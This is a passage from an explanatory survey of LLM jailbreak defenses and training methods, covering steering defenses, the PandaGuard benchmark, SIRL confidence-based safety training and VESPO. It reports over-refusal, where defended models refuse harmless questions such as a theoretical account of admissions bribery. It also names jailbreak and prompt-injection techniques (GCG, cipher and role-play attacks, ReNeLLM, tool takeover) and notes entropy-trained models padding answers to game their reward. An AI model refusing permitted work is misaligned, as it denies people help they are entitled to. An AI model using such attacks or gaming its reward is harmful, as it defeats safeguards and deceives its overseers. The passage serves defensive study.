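*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Changshuo Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed shift with one that depends on the hidden state h. The shift is Δh, where Δ is a learned matrix chosen so that Δh is close to zero for benign prompts and close to a refusal direction for malicious ones. For example, if hidden states had two numbers and all benign prompts looked like (3, 0) or (5, 0), a matrix that responds only to the second number would leave them unchanged but could shift a jailbreak at (3, 2). Real benign prompts vary a little in every direction, so AlphaSteer treats the smallest variations as zero and keeps benign prompts only approximately unchanged.

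Both teams used seven attacks and had GPT-4o judge the answers:

| Model | DSR, no defense | DSR, Jailbreak Antidote | Win rate, Jailbreak Antidote | DSR, new method | Win rate, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 76.6% | 45.9% | 91.9% (AdaSteer) | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 76.9% | 47.3% | 91.9% (AlphaSteer) | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 69.6% | 42.9% | 91.7% (AdaSteer) | 48.4% |
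| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 47.1% | 32.4% | 97.3% (AlphaSteer) | 48.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% | 41.6% | 47.3% | 85.9% (AdaSteer) | 48.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% | 43.9% | 36.8% | 98.2% (AlphaSteer) | 48.5% |

The results for Llama-3.1-8B are close to the 78.0% in the original paper, and the improvement is larger because the undefended model started lower. For Gemma-2-9B, Shen's team reported 78.1%, but the later tests found 41.6% and 43.9%. In the AdaSteer test, Jailbreak Antidote blocked 98% of GCG attacks on Gemma, but it blocked no more than the undefended model did when attackers used ciphers, other languages or AIM, a popular role-play prompt.

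It also made the models less useful in all of these tests, contrary to most of the original win rates. When Sheng and colleagues asked safe questions that sound dangerous, the share that Gemma-2-9B answered fell from 82.0% to 70.8%. Qwen2.5-7B's score on school-level mathematics problems fell from 96% to 78%.

Both teams behind these comparisons wanted their new method to do well and had less reason to find the best settings for an old one. Zhao and colleagues also tuned AdaSteer on a small set of jailbreaks, separate from the test prompts, while Shen's team used none to find its safety direction. The two tests disagree on individual attacks. Against ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside another task, Jailbreak Antidote blocked 3% of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B in one test and 73% in the other, although the undefended model blocked almost none in either. The second test also found a lower win rate,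 so that team may have used a stronger push. Even so, the newer methods lead by a wide margin on all three models, and the weak result on Gemma appears in both tests.

The AlphaSteer experiments also illustrate why the DSR should be read alongside a second score. When the team added its refusal direction to every prompt at full strength, the DSR was 99% to 100% on all three models, but the win rates were 10.4%, 4.5% and 3.5%.

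A more recent defense doesn't use a safety direction. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted hidden states from seven kinds of jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the kinds occupied different regions, which partly overlapped with benign prompts. They acknowledge that such plots can't rule out a shared direction. Their method measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens while writing, compared with while reading the prompt. The wider the spread and the longer it lasts, the more the method reduces the change that one layer makes to the hidden state. It can cut that change to, for example, 70% of its usual size, or reverse it.

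TERM reached DSRs of 97.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, 98.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and 89.3% on Gemma-2-9B. It wrongly refused 1.4%, 0.6% and 6.8% of safe questions, respectively. The paper's DSRs for Jailbreak Antidote match those in *AdaSteer* for every attack, so they are probably not new measurements. Dang and colleagues leave attacks adapted to their defense for future work.

Their tests also show that some of these attacks have become dated and rarely work on newer models. Qwen3.5-9B blocked 94.6% of attacks without any added defense and 95.6% with TERM. TERM helped the smaller and older Qwen3-1.7B more, raising its DSR from 44.6% to 87.0%.

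Researchers have also begun to use steering against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. *CounterSteer* (2026) tests this defense on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, including against attacks that search for weaknesses in the defended agent while it runs. In one test with fixed attacks designed to take over the agent's tools, steering reduced the attack success rate from 67.5% to 1.3% on gpt-oss-20b and from 72.2% to 3.3% on Qwen3-30B. The agents' usefulness under attack rose from 13.8% to 37.5% and from 8.9% to 20.0%, respectively, so they still often failed at the user's task.

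## PandaGuard, Safety Instincts and VESPO: testing defenses and training models

### PandaGuard

Jailbreak Antidote, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer used different attacks and judges, so readers can't directly compare their scores. In May 2025, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) released PandaGuard, a framework for testing many attacks, defenses and models under the same conditions.

PandaGuard divides a test into four parts. The attacker turns a harmful request into a jailbreak. The defender tries to stop the jailbreak, for example by rewording the prompt, filtering it or adjusting hidden states, as Jailbreak Antidote does. The target is the model that answers, and the judge decides whether the answer is harmful. A researcher chooses each part in a configuration file and can change one without changing the others.

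The PandaGuard framework includes 19 attacks and 12 defenses. For its benchmark, PandaBench, the team ran all 19 attacks and 9 of the defenses on 49 models, with 100 harmful requests and four judges. This took about 3 billion tokens. Among earlier frameworks, HarmBench covered 33 models but no defenses, and AISafetyLab had 16 defenses but only one model.

The main measure is the attack success rate, which is 100% minus the defense success rate (DSR). Without defenses, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, and more than 20% of the time on DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen3-1.7B. Newer models were not reliably safer, and some Qwen3 models did worse than Qwen2.5. Adding a defense typically cut the attack success rate by a third to a half.

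The low rates for commercial models such as Claude and GPT-4o probably understate how often someone attacking them directly would succeed. Llama-3.1-8B generated the automated attacks for every target, which keeps the comparison even, but a jailbreak tuned on one model often fails on another.

No defense was best in every respect. Smoothing defenses such as SemanticSmoothLLM were among the strongest but used up to five times as many tokens. Some defenses reduced the quality of ordinary answers by up to 25%. Self-Defense, in which a model checks for harmful content, blocked many attacks but greatly reduced usefulness. A filter that rejects improbable-looking text preserved usefulness but blocked fewer attacks. Shen and colleagues consider paraphrasing the prompt a practical compromise.

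The judges disagreed a lot. One was a rule that counts an answer as a refusal if it begins with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "Sorry", and as a successful jailbreak otherwise. The list of phrases also contains "Hello!", so a harmful answer that begins with "Hello!" counts as a refusal. The other three judges were the language models GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. The rule gave much higher attack success rates than any of them. GPT-4o was the strictest of the three models, although all had the same instructions.

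The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Between the rule and the language models it was only 0.071 to 0.126. The formula is

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the rule counts 40% of answers as jailbreaks and a language model counts 5%, all of them among the rule's 40%. The two agree on 65% of answers, and chance alone would give 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 59%. Kappa is then 0.06 / 0.41, or about 0.15, even though the rule caught everything that the language model did. So a low kappa doesn't have to mean that the judges are erratic. "The model did not refuse" and "the model gave a full harmful answer" are different standards, and a DSR means little until the reader knows which one the researchers used.

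### Safety Instincts: rewarding confidence

Unreliable judges cause even more trouble in training, because RL needs a score for every answer and the model also learns from scoring mistakes. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tries to do without a judge by using the model's own confidence as the score.

Their measure of confidence is entropy. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability p to every token in its vocabulary. The entropy at that position is

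H = −Σ p log p

and the entropy of an answer is the average of H over all its tokens. If the model gives one token 90% and another 10%, H is 0.33 (with natural logarithms). If it gives each of them 50%, H is 0.69. A two-token answer with these values would have an average entropy of 0.51.

The team ran 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four models and found that safe refusals had lower entropy than harmful answers:

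| Model | Refusals | Harmful answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 |

The entropies of refusals and harmful answers overlap a lot. Their averages differed by about 1.0 standard deviation for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. If the entropies followed normal distributions, a randomly chosen refusal would have lower entropy than a randomly chosen harmful answer about 76% of the time in the first model and 66% in the second. Entropy is therefore a usable signal over thousands of examples but a poor way to judge a single answer.

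Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to the original safety training, which repeats a small number of refusal patterns until the model produces them almost automatically. A jailbreak pushes the model towards text it has had less training on. In line with this, entropy was lowest on words that express refusal or risk and highest on words that signal compliance, such as "Sure" and "Certainly".

The training method, SIRL, makes the reward of an answer simply minus its average entropy. For each prompt the model writes four answers, and the algorithm compares them with one another:

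advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the four answers have entropies of 0.4, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.2. Their rewards are −0.4, −0.5, −1.1 and −1.2, with a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.354. The advantages are about 1.13, 0.85, −0.85 and −1.13. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. If the first two are refusals and the others are harmful, the model becomes safer, even though the answers were never labeled as safe or harmful. A penalty limits how far the model moves from the original.

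The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training, without its answers or labels. The reported models trained for 30 steps of 512 prompts, or 15,360 in total, which is presumably the source of the paper's figure of 15,000. By choosing a safety dataset, the team had already partly selected for requests that a model should refuse, so the prompts were not a random sample of what people ask.

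### Results against 20 attacks

The paper compares SIRL with three standard methods that need more supervision. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates safe answers that people have approved. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a separate reward model, trained on human judgments, to score each answer. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

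| Method | DSR over 20 attacks | Win rate on ordinary requests | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.3% | 50.0% | 49.0% | 59.1% |
| SFT | 88.3% | 19.1% | 44.6% | 47.0% |
| DPO | 98.2% | 31.7% | 46.4% | 56.1% |
| RLHF | 87.8% | 52.4% | 49.8% | 59.8% |
| SIRL | 99.1% | 51.9% | 51.2% | 61.0% |

DPO blocked almost as many attacks as SIRL, but made the model much less useful. RLHF kept the model useful but added little safety. The team used an existing reward model for RLHF, so this result may reflect that reward model more than RLHF in general. SIRL's gain on MATH-500 was 11 problems out of 500, which could be chance. More importantly, SIRL did not make the model worse at mathematics.

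The other three models also finished with a DSR of at least 98.7%. Qwen2.5-7B improved the most, from 82.8% to 99.9%, although its win rate fell to 47.7%. Llama-3.2-3B had less room to improve, since it started at 95.6%.

The team had prepared most of these attack prompts in advance using Llama-3.1-8B. In a harder test, automated attacks searched for prompts that would work on each trained model. SIRL still blocked all of them on Llama-3.1-8B. On the two Qwen models, it blocked 94% to 97% of GCG attacks but only 71% to 89% of RandomSearch attacks.

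That is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which gives a DSR of at least 89% against more than 20 methods, "from static prompts to adaptive attacks". The ICLR abstract of *Safety Instincts* changes "adaptive" to "automated" but keeps the 89%. RandomSearch is also automated, so the new wording doesn't remove the discrepancy.

### Confidence is not the same as safety

SIRL can be criticized because its reward doesn't measure harm. A confident refusal gets the same reward whether the question is harmless or dangerous, and a confident harmful answer gets a higher reward than a hesitant refusal. The method works only if the model already refuses harmful requests more confidently than it answers them.

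Comparing answers within a group makes this more serious. Entropies of 0.40, 0.41, 0.47 and 0.48 give the same advantages as the four in the earlier example, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences. So the algorithm updates the model just as strongly when all four answers are safe and nearly equally confident. If the prompt is harmless and one of the four answers is a stock refusal, that refusal may well get the highest advantage.

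Shen and colleagues tested whether confidence was responsible for the improvement. When they reversed the reward to favour high entropy, Llama-3.1-8B's DSR fell from 84.3% to 72.1%. Random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%. Rewarding low perplexity, a related measure of how well the model predicts its own text, raised it to 98.7%. This is good evidence that rewarding confidence makes these models refuse more jailbreaks. But all the models had already gone through safety training. A more revealing experiment would use a model with little safety training, or one trained to comply. The same reward would presumably make such a model comply more consistently.

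Researchers disagree about whether confidence rewards teach a model any mathematics or only make it repeat what it already knows. Shen and colleagues argue that for safety, repeating what it knows is the goal, since a well-trained model should already have strong and consistent habits of refusal. This is reasonable for models with good habits, but it implies that the method can't supply good habits where they are missing.

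They also acknowledge that scores on mathematics first rose during training and then fell, as the models became more conservative and occasionally refused harmless questions. The team stopped at 30 steps because further training added little safety and more refusals. A weaker penalty for departing from the original model had a similar effect, raising the DSR to 99.7% but lowering the score on a general reasoning test by 5.6 points.

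The main results don't include a test of safe questions that sound dangerous, like the one Sheng and colleagues used to show that Jailbreak Antidote refuses too much. The win rate covers ordinary requests, few of which a model would be likely to refuse. The paper's examples of successful defense are not entirely reassuring. In one, a prompt asks for "insider tips" on illegal football betting, for a story. The original model lists factors like player injuries and coaching changes, which sports pages routinely cover, and the trained model refuses. In another, the trained model declines to explain in theory how bribery in university admissions works. Both prompts came from an automated attack, so the framing is suspicious, but a sociologist could sincerely ask the second question.

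SIRL isn't the only method with this problem. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) write that safety training often makes models refuse more harmless prompts, and that using RL to make a model reason before it answers reduces this trade-off without removing its cause. But a method that rewards stock phrases seems especially prone to the problem.

### How far can a model learn from its own confidence?

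Research on mathematical reasoning in language models gives some idea of what happens when such training continues. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a favourable case with Intuitor, a method that also uses a model's confidence as its only reward. (Xuandong Zhao is not one of Shen's co-authors.) Intuitor matched GRPO, which had access to the correct answers, on mathematics benchmarks and carried over better to programming.

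He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, are more pessimistic. They argue that all rewards of this kind "sharpen" a model, making it more certain of whatever it already preferred. Their simplest case rewards the answer that the model gives most often. If that answer has probability p, one update can raise it to at most

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

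where β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the original model. With β = 1, a probability of 0.60 can rise to 0.80 and then to 0.92. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong answer that starts at 0.60 rises in the same way.

In the team's experiments, a small Qwen3 model trained this way on about 17,000 problems at first kept up with one trained on the correct answers. Later its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. The team tried five kinds of reward and many settings, and nearly all eventually failed, the most stable after roughly 1,000 steps. Models trained on entropy often padded their answers with repeated tokens, which are easy to predict and so lower the average entropy. When the team trained on single problems, 22 of 25 runs only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong.

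In Safety Instincts, mathematics scores follow the same pattern on a small scale, rising and then falling. Stopping at 30 steps probably keeps SIRL in the early, useful phase. He and colleagues found that training on 128 problems or fewer avoided collapse, so using fewer prompts might also help. Nobody has shown that this carries over to safety, though.

They prefer a reward that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, such as one based on checking whether an arithmetic expression gives the right total. Checking an expression is much easier than finding one, and the check stays accurate as the model improves. The criticism is sound, but the alternative is harder to apply to safety than to mathematics because safety has no comparably simple check, which is why Shen's team turned to confidence.

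Shen and colleagues conclude that effective alignment can "emerge from within" and allow safety methods to scale "without extensive human oversight". The results support a narrower claim. People at Meta and Alibaba had already decided what the models should refuse and trained them to do so, and SIRL makes the models apply those decisions more consistently when someone tries to get around them. This is useful, and it takes only 15,000 prompts with no labels, but labelling is only one part of oversight. The method can't identify a kind of harm that the first training missed, and it may reinforce mistaken refusals. People also still have to decide when to stop training, using tests of safety and usefulness that come from outside the model.

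### VESPO: learning from outdated answers

Shen's next first-author paper on training, written during his internship at Xiaohongshu, is about the stability of RL rather than safety. It deals with a problem that affects most large RL runs. Generating answers is slow, so developers have a model write a large batch and then update the model many times from it. By the later updates, the answers are stale because an older version of the model wrote them.

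The standard correction is an importance weight. If the current model is twice as likely as the old one to write an answer, that answer should count double. An answer's weight, W, is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens.

In long answers, this product can become very large or very small. If the current model is 1% more likely to choose each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000. If it is 1% less likely, the weight is about 1/23,000. One answer can then dominate an update while others have almost no effect.

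Earlier methods avoid the product. GRPO treats each token separately and ignores tokens whose ratios have moved too far, which only approximates the correct weight. GSPO takes the geometric mean of the ratios, which is 1.01 in this example. But a 10-token answer with the same ratios would also get 1.01, although its true weight is about 1.1 and the true weight in this example is about 21,000.

Shen and colleagues keep the weight of the whole answer and pass it through a function, or kernel, that limits its influence:

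φ(W) = W^a · e^(b(1 − W))

The power makes small weights smaller, and the exponential suppresses large ones. An answer that the old and current models are equally likely to write has W = 1 and keeps a weight of 1. The team uses a = 2 and b = 3 for answers that scored above their group's average, and a = 3 and b = 2 for those below it:

| W | New weight, good answer | New weight, bad answer |
|---|---|---|
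| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| 5 | less than 0.001 | 0.04 |

A good answer that has already become twice as likely gets only a small further boost. A bad answer that has become half as likely gets a reduced penalty, so training doesn't keep penalizing something the model has mostly stopped doing. An answer with a weight of 21,000 has practically no influence. This makes training more stable but introduces some bias, since the kernel no longer weights the answers exactly as the current model would.

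The team derived the form of the kernel φ by solving an optimization problem. The goal is to find a distribution of answers that stays close to what the old model wrote and leans towards what the current model would write, while keeping the average importance weight below a limit. The theory doesn't determine a and b, which the team chose by experiment.

In the main test of staleness, the team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics and varied the number of updates per batch. These are average scores on four mathematics tests:

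| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0% | 59.9% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 59.1% | 51.7% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 51.1% | 58.3% | 50.5% | 67.3% |
| 32 | 52.4% | 50.0% | 20.9% | 64.5% |
| 64 | 48.6% | 47.6% | 16.5% | 61.8% |

SAPO, which smoothly limits each token's ratio, collapsed at 32 updates. VESPO lost 8 points between 4 and 64 updates, so staleness still hurts performance somewhat, but its worst result was better than the best result from either GRPO or GSPO.

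The advantage was smaller on other models. With eight updates per batch, VESPO tied with SAPO at 60.9% on Qwen3-8B-Base and led GRPO by 1.5 points on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The large Qwen model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Small changes can alter that routing, and Shen and colleagues suggest this is why VESPO helps that model most. On three programming tests with the same settings, VESPO averaged 63.0%, against 61.8% for the next best method.

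As in the self-distillation paper, the scores come from each method's best checkpoint on the test problems. The competing methods were run with their published settings. The experiments cover only tasks whose answers a program can check, on models of up to 30 billion parameters, so they don't show whether VESPO would stabilize training on a vaguer reward, such as a judge's opinion of safety.

Shen reports on his website that Hugging Face, which hosts many open AI models, has added VESPO to TRL, its library for training language models with methods such as RL, so other developers can already try it.
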